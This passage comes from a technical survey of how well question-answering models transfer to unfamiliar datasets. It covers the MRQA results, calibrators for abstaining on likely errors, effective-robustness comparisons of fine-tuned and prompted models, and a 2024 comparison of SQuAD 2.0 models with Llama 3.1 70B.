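Longpre and colleagues, whose Apple entry Delphi came second with 70.8, improved transfer by training the model to abstain when a segment of a passage did not contain the answer. BERT and XLNet read a limited number of tokens at a time, so developers cut long passages into overlapping segments. In the six training sets, 47% of the segments did not contain the answer. Developers usually dropped these from training, although the model would still have to read such segments in the test. Keeping them raised the out-of-domain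 F1 of a smaller XLNet from 59.6 to 61.2 when segments were 512 tokens long. Paraphrasing the questions and passages by translating them into German and back gave no improvement.

Systems that did better on the training datasets also did better on the unfamiliar ones. To test whether BERT-Large scored lower because it lacked suitable examples, Fisch and colleagues fine-tuned it further on each development set in turn. Its average rose by 4.6 points, but D-NET, which had not trained on any of the six datasets, still beat it on five of them. Here, a better pretrained model helped more than a modest number of examples from the target dataset.

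### Which differences between datasets matter

Six differences recur in these experiments. The experiments used different models and scoring measures, so the numbers give only a rough idea of each difference's relative importance.

The source of the training passages can affect a model's score even when the questions stay the same. Talmor and Berant paired the TriviaQA questions with three sets of passages: Wikipedia articles, Bing snippets and Google snippets. When tested on the Google snippets, a BERT model had an exact match score of 60.7 if trained on Google snippets, 57.2 if trained on Bing snippets and 48.4 if trained on Wikipedia articles.

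In MRQA, however, the source of the passage seemed to make no difference. Li and colleagues found that D-NET averaged 72.4 on the test sets drawn from Wikipedia, news and web pages, the sources of all its training data, and 72.6 on the rest. Training on several sources may have helped, but the groups also differ in difficulty. D-NET scored 89.0 on RelationExtraction and 61.5 on DROP, both in the first group, and such differences could easily hide the effect of the source. The SQuADShifts experiments, where new text alone lowered scores by 4 to 17 points, are better evidence of that effect.

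Another difference is whether the person who wrote the question had seen the passage. SQuAD's workers had the paragraph in front of them and could reuse its wording, while the questions in Natural Questions are Google queries typed by people who had not seen the passage. Both datasets have short Wikipedia passages and short answers, yet the SQuAD model got 48.7 on Natural Questions, compared with 73.5 for the model trained on it. Some of this 25-point difference probably comes from other features, such as which words the annotators included in an answer. In MRQA, D-NET averaged 73.0 on the five datasets whose questions were written without the passage and 72.2 on the seven whose questions were based on it. Four of D-NET's six training sets also had questions written without the passage, so it was trained on many such questions.

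The length and form of the answer affect the score even when the model finds the right part of the text. Answers average 14 words in QuAC and 3 in SQuAD, and the SQuAD model scored only 20.2 on QuAC, although the missing conversations also lowered its score. On BioProcess, D-NET's exact match was 61.3 and its F1 was 75.6, so many of its answers overlapped with the reference but had different boundaries. On ComplexWebQuestions, exact match and F1 were almost the same, at 67.8 and 68.3. Long answers are a bigger problem in medical and legal documents.

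Li and colleagues sorted the MRQA test sets by the main skill they require. D-NET averaged 79.2 on sets that require matching a question to a sentence, 68.7 on those that require reasoning, and 61.5 on arithmetic, a category that contained only DROP. Most of the training questions required only matching, so the lower scores on reasoning and arithmetic could come from too little training on those skills, harder questions, or both.

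The phrasing of a question can affect transfer more than the reasoning it requires. HotpotQA and WikiHop both require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, but WikiHop's questions are pairs of an entity and a relation rather than ordinary sentences. Talmor and Berant's model trained on HotpotQA got an exact match of 10.2 on WikiHop, and the best model not trained on WikiHop got only 12.6. A model first trained on a mixture of five datasets reached 50.5 after further training on up to 15,000 WikiHop examples, so the low scores came largely from the unfamiliar phrasing.

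Datasets also differ in how many of their questions are unanswerable and in the ways those questions lack an answer. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, fine-tuned BERT-Large on SQuAD 2.0, where it got an F1 of 81.0. They then tested it on simple questions about single sentences taken mainly from a dataset of news events. Some sentences contained no possible answer, such as one that reports an arrest without a date, paired with the question "When was the arrest?" The model abstained on only 28.5% of these questions. When the sentence contained a date or place that might be mistaken for the answer, the model abstained on 20.8%.

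Sulem and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on MNLI, a dataset that labels whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, before training it on SQuAD. With this extra step, the abstention rate on the easier questions rose from 28.5% to 75.6%, but the SQuAD 2.0 score rose by only 1 point. The SQuAD score was therefore a very poor predictor of how the models would handle unanswerable questions from another source.

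Current language models seem to carry a more general signal that a passage lacks the answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether a question is answerable. They evaluated the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a random unanswerable question gets a higher score than a random answerable one, so guessing gives 0.5. In one test, they trained classifiers on either SQuAD 2.0 or MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that combine several facts, and tested them on the other. Across six open-weight models, the AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.90.

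The signal did not carry over to every kind of unanswerable question. Classifiers trained on questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented mathematics or discovered it, did little better than guessing on one set of maths problems with missing information. A model that has the signal may also still answer instead of abstaining. Using such a classifier to block answers worked better than letting the model answer freely but worse than a one-line instruction to abstain when unsure.

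### Abstaining when the model is likely to be wrong

A model can also fail on a question whose answer is in the passage, and ideally it would abstain in those cases too. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested whether a model's confidence is reliable enough to use for deciding when it should abstain on unfamiliar text.

One study fine-tuned the smaller BERT model on SQuAD 1.1 and tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from another dataset, to imitate users who ask about both familiar and unfamiliar text. The other datasets were TriviaQA, HotpotQA, NewsQA, Natural Questions and SearchQA, and every question had an answer. The model's exact match score was 81.0 on SQuAD, between 40.5 and 48.4 on the first four of the other datasets, and 18.0 on SearchQA.

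The simplest way to abstain uses the model's own probability. The model gives every span in the passage a probability, and its confidence c is the highest of these:

c = maxᵧ P(y | passage, question)

The system answers if its confidence, c, is at least some threshold and abstains otherwise. Raising the threshold makes the answers more accurate but reduces coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. Kamath and colleagues measured the highest coverage the system could reach with 80% of its answers correct, and with 90%.

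BERT computes these probabilities with a softmax, which only compares positions within the same passage, so a wrong span can get a high probability if the others are worse. On unfamiliar data the probabilities were lower on average, as they should be, but still too high. Spans given a probability of 0.6 were correct about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on the other datasets.

No single threshold can suit both familiar and unfamiliar questions. At the threshold that gave 80% accuracy overall, 38% of the questions the model answered were unfamiliar, and it got only 58% of those right, compared with 92% of the SQuAD questions it answered. It answered too many unfamiliar questions and abstained on familiar ones it would have got right.

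To address this, the team used a calibrator, a second, much smaller model that predicts whether the first model's answer is correct. The calibrator was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its seven inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the predicted answer, and BERT's five highest probabilities. The team trained it on SQuAD questions that BERT had not seen and on questions from one of the other datasets. They always tested it on a different one of those other datasets, and averaged the results over all 20 pairings.

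| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| BERT's own probability, after extra training on 2,000 questions from another dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

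The bottom row shows the highest coverage that any confidence measure could reach with the original BERT model. BERT answers about 60% of the questions in the mixture correctly. A perfect measure would rank all the correct answers first, and the system could then add wrong ones until its accuracy fell to 80%, which gives 60 / 0.8, or about 75% coverage. The calibrator closed less than a third of the gap between the coverage from BERT's own probability and this limit at 80% accuracy, and about a sixth at 90%.

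Passage length was one of the calibrator's most useful inputs. Without it, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Long passages contain more candidate spans and are also a sign that a question does not come from SQuAD. Without BERT's probabilities, coverage fell to 24.6%. Detecting unfamiliar questions and refusing them gave a coverage of 37.9%, which was worse than using the probabilities alone, because BERT gets many unfamiliar questions right.

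The calibrator helped most when its extra training data resembled the test data. Training it on either TriviaQA or SearchQA, which both use web snippets in these experiments, helped on the other, while no other dataset helped much with HotpotQA. The calibrator's advantage almost disappeared when all the test questions came from one source, because it mainly corrects the mismatch between familiar and unfamiliar questions. Someone choosing a threshold would still need labelled examples from that source to know how accurate the answers would be.

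Exact-match scoring makes the system look somewhat more overconfident than it is. The team read 100 TriviaQA answers that the system had given confidently and exact match had marked wrong. Of these, 62 were valid alternatives or started or ended at slightly different points from the reference answer. On HotpotQA, 34 out of 100 were.

Recognising unanswerable questions was a separate skill. Using the calibrator to identify the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 gave an exact match of 54.0, only about 5 points above always abstaining. Fine-tuning BERT on SQuAD 2.0 instead of 1.1 barely changed the calibrator's performance on the mixed data.

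Developers who can label some of the target data can do better by adding it to the training set. When Kamath and colleagues added 2,000 examples from the target dataset to BERT's training data, its exact match rose from 18.0 to 59.8 on SearchQA and from 42.8 to 54.9 on Natural Questions, but only from 48.4 to 50.5 on TriviaQA. BERT's own probabilities then gave a better trade-off between coverage and accuracy than a calibrator trained on the same examples.

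## 350 models compared at equal SQuAD scores

The 2019 and 2020 experiments compared fine-tuned models with one another. In 2022, Awadalla and colleagues compared fine-tuned and prompted models together. They scored more than 350 models, with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters (weights), on SQuAD 1.1 and 15 other datasets. A model that is good at reading comprehension tends to score well on every dataset, so a high score on a new one may only reflect a high score on SQuAD. The team therefore looked for models that did better on the other datasets than their SQuAD scores would predict.

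### The models, the methods and the datasets

The models include encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, and encoder-decoders such as T5 and BART, which read the input with one network and write text with another. The rest are GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and OPT, which are decoder-only models that write text one token at a time. The largest OPT model has 175 billion parameters. The team adapted the models to question answering in seven ways.

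| Method | What changes in the model | SQuAD examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a span predictor | All weights, plus new vectors for the start and end of the answer | Full training set |
| Fine-tuning to write the answer | All weights | Full training set |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | A small share of the weights, or a few added ones | Full training set |
| Fine-tuning with robustness training | All weights | Full training set |
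| Fine-tuning on a small sample | All weights | 16 to 1,024 |
| Few-shot prompting | Nothing | 1 or 4, in the prompt |
| Zero-shot prompting | Nothing | None |

The researchers call the second method prompt fine-tuning because its training examples are laid out like prompts. It changes the model's weights, so the resulting models are fine-tuned models. The parameter-efficient methods include adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into a frozen network, and LoRA, which trains a compact correction to the existing weights. Both kinds of robustness training, RXF and FreeLB, disturb the model's internal representation of the text during training so that small changes affect its answers less. The researchers fine-tuned on a small sample both with a span predictor and with written answers.

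Each prompt contained a passage, the question after "Question:", and then "Answer:", with no instruction. In one of the team's examples, the passage is about student media at the University of Notre Dame, the question is how many student newspapers there are, and the answer is "three". The models could generate at most 20 tokens.

Four of the 15 other datasets are the sets of new questions that Miller and colleagues collected for SQuAD. The remaining 11 are from the MRQA competition, and consist of its six development sets and its five training sets other than SQuAD. The 15 datasets have about 95,000 test questions in total, all with answers. A model's overall result is the average of its 15 F1 scores, so the 674 questions from RACE count as much as the 16,980 from SearchQA.

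### How effective robustness works

The method comes from image recognition. In 2020, Taori, Dave and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on photographs from other sources. Models with higher accuracy on ImageNet had higher accuracy on the other photographs too, in a very regular pattern. So if a new training method raises accuracy on unfamiliar photographs, it may just have made the model better at recognising objects in general. To separate the two effects, the team defined effective robustness as

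ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the score of model f on the reference test set, and acc₂(f) is its score on the new one. The function β gives the score on the new set expected from an ordinary model with the same reference score. In the question-answering study, the scores are F1, the reference is SQuAD, and the ordinary models are the fully fine-tuned ones. Their effective robustness is about zero on average by construction.

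To find β, the researchers plot each ordinary model as a point, with its reference score on the horizontal axis and its new score on the vertical axis, and fit a straight line. They first convert the scores, written as fractions between 0 and 1, to the logit scale:

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

The regression supplies the slope w and the intercept b, and expit, the inverse of the logit, turns the result back into a score. Taori and colleagues chose the logit scale because it gave the best straight-line fits. It stretches the distances between scores near 0 and 100, so an improvement from 90 to 95, which halves the errors, adds 0.75 on the logit scale, while an improvement from 50 to 55 adds 0.20.

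As an example with invented numbers, suppose the fit gives w = 0.6 and b = −0.8. For a model that scores 75 on SQuAD, logit(0.75) is 1.10, and 0.6 × 1.10 − 0.8 is −0.14. The inverse logit of −0.14 is 0.465, so the model's expected score on the new datasets is 46.5. If it actually scores 60, its effective robustness is 13.5 points.

| Invented model | SQuAD | New datasets | Expected from the line | Effective robustness |
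|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 90 | 62 | 62.7 | −0.7 |
| Large, prompted | 75 | 60 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| Small, prompted | 40 | 38 | 26.1 | 11.9 |

The fine-tuned model scores highest on the new datasets but has the lowest effective robustness, because its SQuAD score already predicted a score of about 62 there. The large prompted model scores almost as high on the new datasets, which is surprising given its SQuAD score of only 75.

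### Which models lie above the line

Nearly every model had a lower average F1 on the 15 datasets than on SQuAD, and the models with the best SQuAD scores had the biggest drops.

Prompted models were the clearest exception to the trend among fine-tuned models. Both zero-shot and few-shot models were well above the trend line, meaning they usually scored higher on other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. But prompted models had much lower SQuAD scores than the best fine-tuned models, which roughly cancelled out this advantage. As a result, the best few-shot model and the best fine-tuned model tied on the other datasets, even though the fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD.

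The few-shot models reached this tie even though their passages were shortened. To save space, Awadalla and colleagues cut the passages in the worked examples to 100 tokens and the test passage to 200. They describe no such cut for zero-shot prompts. SQuAD's paragraphs average about 120 words, so most test passages fit. NewsQA and TriviaQA passages average several hundred words, so the cut may often have removed the answer. The measured advantage of few-shot prompting on long passages is therefore probably too small.

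Among the models that learned from small samples, those with a span predictor stayed close to the line of the fully fine-tuned models, while those that wrote their answers were above it. The two largest models that wrote their answers, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, which have over a billion parameters each, were higher still. Their size or their architecture could explain this, since the team fine-tuned no other model of that size on small samples.

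For the GPT models, effective robustness fell as the sample grew from 16 to 1,024 examples, while the SQuAD score rose. Scores on the other datasets did not keep pace with the SQuAD score, but they did not necessarily fall, so a developer who cares only about the score on new data could still gain from the additional examples. The section "What fine-tuning does to a large language model's transfer" covers the causes.

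Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, tested the related idea that models which need less training data to reach a given score also transfer better. They used 14 datasets from three tasks and varied model size, the adaptation method or the amount of pretraining data. Models that needed less data transferred better on average for some tasks and some of these changes, but not for others. On individual datasets, the model that needed more data sometimes transferred better.

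The evidence is less clear for models trained on all of SQuAD to write their answers. Awadalla and colleagues say that this training preserves some of the robustness of zero-shot prompting, but their list of exceptions to the general trend includes only zero-shot models, few-shot models and models that learned to write answers from small samples. Any gain in robustness from writing answers after full training is probably modest.

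### Changes that made little difference

Encoders, encoder-decoders and decoder-only models all fell on the same line when they had a span predictor and were fine-tuned on the full training set. These models were pretrained on different text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. Still, architecture could have a large effect only if the pretraining text had an opposite effect that hid it.

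To test the effect of model size, the team compared larger and smaller versions of BERT and of GPT-2, since the versions within each family share an architecture and pretraining data. Size was not strongly related to effective robustness. Larger models tend to score higher on other datasets, but by about as much as expected from their higher SQuAD scores.

Adapters, LoRA and similar methods were neither more nor less robust than fine-tuning every weight, for both span prediction and written answers. They could plausibly have kept more of the model's general ability, and with it the benefits of prompting, because they leave most of the pretrained weights unchanged. The two kinds of robustness training did not help noticeably either, although earlier work had reported improvements on other tasks in comparisons of only a few models.

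Most fine-tuned models in the collection were trained only once, so some of the scatter could be due to chance. To check this, the team trained RoBERTa-Large six times with different data orders and different starting values for the span predictor. Average effective robustness differed negligibly between runs.

### New Wikipedia questions, SearchQA and DROP

The overall pattern is an average of 15 datasets, and three of them departed from it.

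On the new Wikipedia questions, every kind of model scored about the same as it had on SQuAD. Hardly any model lost much, so no method could be much more robust than another. This fits the small drop of 1.5 points that Miller and colleagues measured on the same questions.

Prompting had the least advantage on SearchQA. Most zero-shot and few-shot models did no better there than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score, and the smaller ones did worse. Only GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and the 175-billion-parameter OPT stayed above the fine-tuned models' line. That line was also flatter than on other datasets, so improvements on SQuAD carried over less to SearchQA.

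The 200-token limit might explain part of the few-shot result, because SearchQA's passages consist of many snippets joined together, but it can't easily explain the zero-shot result. Another possible explanation is that small language models perform poorly on long lists of loosely related snippets, regardless of how they score on SQuAD's coherent paragraphs.

On DROP, the arithmetic dataset, scores rose slowly until models reached about 70 on SQuAD and then much faster. The 2019 MRQA results are consistent with this, since the winning system's largest lead over the organisers' BERT-Large baseline, 18 points, was on DROP.

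A bend like this can distort measurements of effective robustness. A straight line fitted to the steep part of the curve and extended to weaker models will run below the true curve, so any model with a low SQuAD score will appear robust, even an ordinary fine-tuned one. Span-prediction models trained on small samples help test whether this explains the advantage of prompting, because they have lower SQuAD scores but aren't expected to be unusually robust. Averaged over the 15 datasets, they followed a trend similar to that of the fully fine-tuned models, so a bend is unlikely to explain prompting's overall advantage, though it could explain the advantage on DROP.

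### Robust models with low scores

A model can have high effective robustness and still perform poorly. In the invented table, the small prompted model is almost as robust as the large one, but it scores only 38 on the new datasets.

Taori and colleagues saw this in some image models trained on pictures with tiny, deliberately misleading changes. On a test that takes the worst result from a group of neighbouring video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But they were 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ordinary models they were derived from, because the training had lowered their accuracy in general.

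For this reason the team proposed a second number, relative robustness:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Relative robustness is the difference in score on the new data between a model f′ with some intervention and the same model f without it. A useful intervention should raise both relative and effective robustness. The question-answering study similarly compares the scores of the best fine-tuned and best few-shot models on new data, which were roughly equal.

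F1's penalty for extra words can also make a model seem to have effective robustness when it has none. Suppose a model scores 85 on SQuAD and 56 on the new datasets, exactly as the invented line predicts. If it adds unnecessary words to its answers and loses a fifth of each score, it gets 68 and 44.8. The line predicts 41.4 for a model with 68 on SQuAD, so the extra words seem to add 3.4 points of effective robustness.

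Prompted models are more likely than span predictors to have this problem. The prompted models in the 2022 study were not told to be brief, and the zero-shot models had no example of a SQuAD-style answer. The few-shot models had seen one or four SQuAD answers, so they should have been less affected. A span predictor trained on SQuAD has learned how long SQuAD answers usually are. The study did not measure how much of the prompted models' advantage came from this problem.

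### The choice of SQuAD as the reference

SQuAD is in-distribution only for models trained on it. For a zero-shot model, it is another unfamiliar dataset, so the reference score does not measure the model's in-distribution performance.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed how much the choice of reference test set can matter. They compared image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs from the web, by testing both on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set. With ImageNet accuracy as the reference, the YFCC models were above the ImageNet models' line and looked more robust. When the same ImageNet-V2 results were compared with accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC, the ImageNet models looked more robust.

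A model usually does worse on a reference test that does not match its training data. This lower reference score lowers the expected score on the new data, so the actual score looks high by comparison.

Question-answering scores can reverse in the same way. Sen and Saffari's experiment, described in the previous section, included one BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 and another on NewsQA. Both were tested on Natural Questions, which neither had trained on.

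| Model fine-tuned on | F1 on SQuAD 2.0 | F1 on NewsQA | F1 on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 41.1 | 48.7 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 60.1 | 41.7 |

Which model seems to transfer better to Natural Questions depends entirely on the reference dataset. The SQuAD model scores 26.9 points lower on Natural Questions than on SQuAD, while the NewsQA model scores only 10.4 points lower. Compared with their scores on NewsQA, however, the NewsQA model drops by 18.4 points and the SQuAD model gains 7.6. On Natural Questions itself, the SQuAD model scores 7 points higher than the NewsQA model, whichever reference is used. These are simple differences rather than effective robustness, and abstentions on unanswerable questions affect the scores.

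Shi and colleagues proposed using one reference test for each training source and predicting the new score from both:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

Here x and y are a model's scores on the two reference tests. The formula describes a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness is now a model's height above the plane. To fit the plane, the team trained additional models on mixtures of the two sources in various proportions.

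Using two references removed most of the apparent gains. Models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned web images, had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points with ImageNet as the only reference and about zero with two. For YFCC models, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The second reference also improved the predictions. On a test set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, ImageNet alone explained 22% of the variation among the models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both, and the two references together explained 98%.

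Some models that the team had not used to fit the plane still scored above it. One type, from another research group, had learned partly from altered versions of its training images and averaged 3.2 points above the plane. Another type, which the team made by averaging the weights of LAION models before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet, was 4.7 points above it. The team could not say what the training distribution of such models was, so it drew no firm conclusion about them.

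If the result holds for text, some or all of the prompted models' robustness in the 2022 study comes from measuring it against a test set that matches other models' training data. The correction is hard to repeat for language models because it requires a labelled test set that matches each model's training data. No reading-comprehension test obviously matches the web pages, books and forum posts a general-purpose model trains on, and developers often keep the training data private. Shi and colleagues left language for future work.

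Few-shot prompting falls between zero-shot prompting and fine-tuning. The examples in the prompt come from SQuAD, so SQuAD is a fairer reference for few-shot models than for zero-shot ones, but one or four examples are a very weak form of training.

The objection does not affect the tie between the best fine-tuned and the best few-shot model, which depends only on their scores on the 15 datasets. Nor does it affect the results on architecture, size and adapters, which compare models that all trained on SQuAD. The weakest result is the size of the gap between prompted models and the line, because it combines any better transfer with the disadvantage prompted models have on SQuAD, which they were not fine-tuned on.

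### Newer studies

The models in the 2022 comparison are now outdated. The prompted ones had no instruction tuning, and later models are far better at following a request for a short answer. There have since been three kinds of follow-up to the main results.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, built a test suite of five language tasks, each with one training dataset and three harder test datasets. For extractive question answering, the training dataset is SQuAD and the test datasets are NewsQA, SearchQA and AdversarialQA. AdversarialQA consists of questions about SQuAD's passages that people wrote to fool a model. The researchers produced fine-tuned models of different quality by varying model size, the number of training steps and examples, and the share of weights that could change.

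For question answering, they found a bent line, as the earlier study had on DROP. Scores on the harder datasets rose slowly at first and faster after a turning point. Part of the bend may come from plotting ordinary scores, since a line that is straight on the logit scale usually looks curved on an ordinary one. On other tasks the relationship was usually straight. In a few cases it was V-shaped, meaning that as models improved on the original dataset, their scores on the new data fell at first and then rose.

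Yuan and colleagues also tested five larger models, including LLaMA and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, with zero-shot prompts, worked examples and fine-tuning. Over the whole suite, fine-tuned models performed better on the familiar datasets when they had enough training data, and large models with worked examples in the prompt performed better on the unfamiliar ones. This result is more favourable to prompting than the tie in 2022.

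However, the team's choice of datasets favored prompting. From each source of text, they preferred the dataset on which a fine-tuned model's performance dropped the most. For question answering, that model was a large version of T5 trained on SQuAD. Tests chosen this way tend to make fine-tuning look bad, even if prompted models are no better on typical new data. On data that resembles Wikipedia or news, prompting probably has a smaller advantage than the suite suggests.

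The second follow-up, *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), fine-tuned models from the OPT, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Llama 2 families on SQuAD and tested them on the four SQuADShifts sets. The models had about 125 million to 7 billion parameters and were pretrained on different text. Two of them, Alpaca and Vicuna, were instruction-tuned versions of Llama. When scores on each test set were plotted against SQuAD scores, all the models fell on the same line. This supports the 2022 result that fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score do about equally well on other datasets, regardless of which model they were fine-tuned from.

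The researchers used this regularity to estimate scores on new data without any labelled answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune several models on SQuAD, giving each span predictor different random starting values.
2. Have every model answer the SQuAD development questions and the new questions, and compute the F1 between the answers of each pair of models, as if one model's answers were the references.
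3. Fit a line between the agreement on SQuAD and the agreement on the new questions.
4. Apply the same slope and intercept to each model's SQuAD score.

The method works because, for these models, the line for agreement almost coincides with the line for correctness. Its estimates were off by an average of 3.6% of the true score on Reddit and on Amazon, 1.6% on the New York Times set and 6.3% on the new Wikipedia set. On the same four datasets, the best competing methods were off by 9.2%, 7.3%, 2.8% and 5.2%, respectively. When the copies shared the same random starting values and differed only in the order of their training examples, they agreed too often on unfamiliar text, and the error on Reddit rose from 3.5% to 9.6% in a test with smaller models.

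The same researchers did not find this pattern for zero-shot prompting. They tested versions of OLMo, an open 7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points during pretraining. The versions' SQuAD scores were only weakly related to their scores on new text, and agreement between versions was no better a predictor. Awadalla and colleagues had found a fairly tight trend among few-shot models, but those models came from different families and probably covered a much wider range of scores, which makes a trend easier to see.

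Fine-tuned models lose more on unfamiliar text than prompted models do, but a developer can estimate the loss in advance from unlabelled questions. This is an advantage of fine-tuned models, because a developer would need to label some of the new questions to know how well a prompted model does.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) measures robustness without a fitted line, using real users' requests to language models instead of reading comprehension. The researchers split collections of these requests into 192 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data, fine-tuned 81 models on the familiar parts, and compared each with a model fine-tuned on the unfamiliar part. The latter's performance directly estimates what was achievable on the new data, as did that of Talmor and Berant's models trained on the target dataset in 2019. This method avoids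 having to choose a common reference test but requires training data from every target.

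## Models fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 against Llama 3.1 70B

The prompted models in the 2022 comparison had no instruction tuning, and they never had to abstain because every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer. In December 2024, Fischer and colleagues compared three fine-tuned models with six instruction-tuned prompted models on SQuAD 2.0, where half of the development questions are unanswerable. They then gave the fine-tuned models and the best prompted model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, 1,000 questions from each of five other datasets.

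The best fine-tuned model, a RoBERTa, had an F1 of 82.4 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 73.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama beat all the fine-tuned models on three of the five other datasets. Both results depend heavily on the prompts and the scoring method.

### The models and the prompt

The fine-tuned models came from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, has 67 million parameters, and RoBERTa has 124 million. Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5, has 223 million. All three answer by marking a span in the passage. The prompted models were OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, whose size is not public, and five Llama models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

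Earlier work handled unanswerable questions by querying the model twice, first to check whether the passage answered the question and then, if it did, to get the answer. Fischer and colleagues combined both steps in one prompt to halve the number of queries. The prompt contains the phrase "let's think step by step", which usually leads a model to write out its reasoning. But its last lines instruct the model to return only a short quotation from the passage, so a model that follows them cannot write out its reasoning. The only worked example, a question about Beyoncé's religion, has an answer, so the prompt never shows a correct abstention.

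The team also applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already occurred. They wanted short replies that stayed close to the passage. In common implementations, however, the penalty also applies to tokens in the prompt, so it may have discouraged the word-for-word copying that the task requires.

The team wrote simple rules to remove polite phrases and made-up end-of-answer markers from the Llama models' answers, which greatly raised those models' scores. To keep the comparison with the fine-tuned models fair, they did not tailor the rules to each model.

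### Answerable and unanswerable questions

The table gives results on the 11,873 SQuAD 2.0 development questions. It has one column for the unanswerable questions because exact match and F1 are always equal on them.

| Model | F1, all questions | F1, answerable | Exact match, answerable | Correct abstentions, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 82.4 | 81.4 | 76.5 | 83.5 |
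| DistilBERT (fine-tuned) | 70.2 | 68.1 | 63.6 | 72.2 |
| Flan-T5 (fine-tuned) | 66.0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7 | 65.8 | 32.6 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.6 | 70.0 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7 | 74.2 | 60.1 | 31.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.1 | 59.4 | 46.9 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 80.8 | 68.4 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.3 | 55.3 | 40.7 | 1.3 |

The overall F1 is an average of the two kinds of question, weighted by their numbers:

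overall F1 = (5,928 × F1 on answerable + 5,945 × F1 on unanswerable) / 11,873

The overall score is (5,928 × 80.84 + 5,945 × 13.71) / 11,873 = 47.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and (5,928 × 81.39 + 5,945 × 83.48) / 11,873 = 82.4 for RoBERTa. The 35-point gap comes almost entirely from the unanswerable questions. Llama 3.1 8B found the answer about as well as RoBERTa when the passage contained one, but it almost always answered even when the passage did not. Its overall score was therefore below the 50.1 that a program gets by abstaining on every question.

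Llama 3.1 70B abstained on unanswerable questions almost as reliably as RoBERTa, but its F1 on answerable questions ranked seventh among the nine models, 15 points below that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

The ranking of the prompted models depends on the share of unanswerable questions. If each Llama model kept its scores on answerable and unanswerable questions, the two would tie on a dataset with about 18% unanswerable questions. At 10%, the 8B model would score 74.1 and the 70B model 67.4. Half of SQuAD 2.0's questions are unanswerable, which favours the more cautious 70B model. Fischer and colleagues used SQuAD 2.0 to choose which language model to test on the other datasets.

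The scores varied less with the type of question. RoBERTa scored highest on every question word, from "who" to "how". All models did worst on "why" questions, and the team suggested this might reflect weak causal reasoning. Another possible reason is that the answer to a "why" question is often a whole clause, and readers can easily disagree about where it starts and ends.

### Right answers that fail a string comparison

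On answerable questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 32.6 on exact match and 65.8 on F1, a gap of 33 points, compared with 5 points for RoBERTa. Llama's gap comes from answers that only partly match a reference. It gave such answers to more than a third of the answerable questions, and many of them were probably correct.

Fischer and colleagues measured how close the answers that failed exact match were to the reference answers, using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. They recalculated exact match while allowing a set number of these edits. Allowing two or three made little difference to any model's score. Allowing eight to ten sharply raised the score of Llama 3.1 70B, and the team concluded that cleaning its replies more thoroughly would have raised its score.

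The method cannot distinguish a wordy answer from a wrong one. "Methodist household" is ten changes away from "Methodist", so an allowance of ten would count it as correct. The same allowance would also count "Catholic" as correct, because nine changes can turn any string of up to nine letters into "Methodist". The jump is still informative because it occurred for only one model. A sudden rise at a particular length suggests that Llama 3.1 70B often added a similar short string to its answers.

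GPT-4 Turbo's misses were much longer. Its replies to unanswerable questions differed from the correct response by an average of 32 characters. About half matched it exactly, so the rest must have differed by around 64 characters on average. These could be long quotations or sentences explaining that the passage does not contain the answer. The scoring program marks such an explanation wrong, although a reader would count it as a correct abstention.

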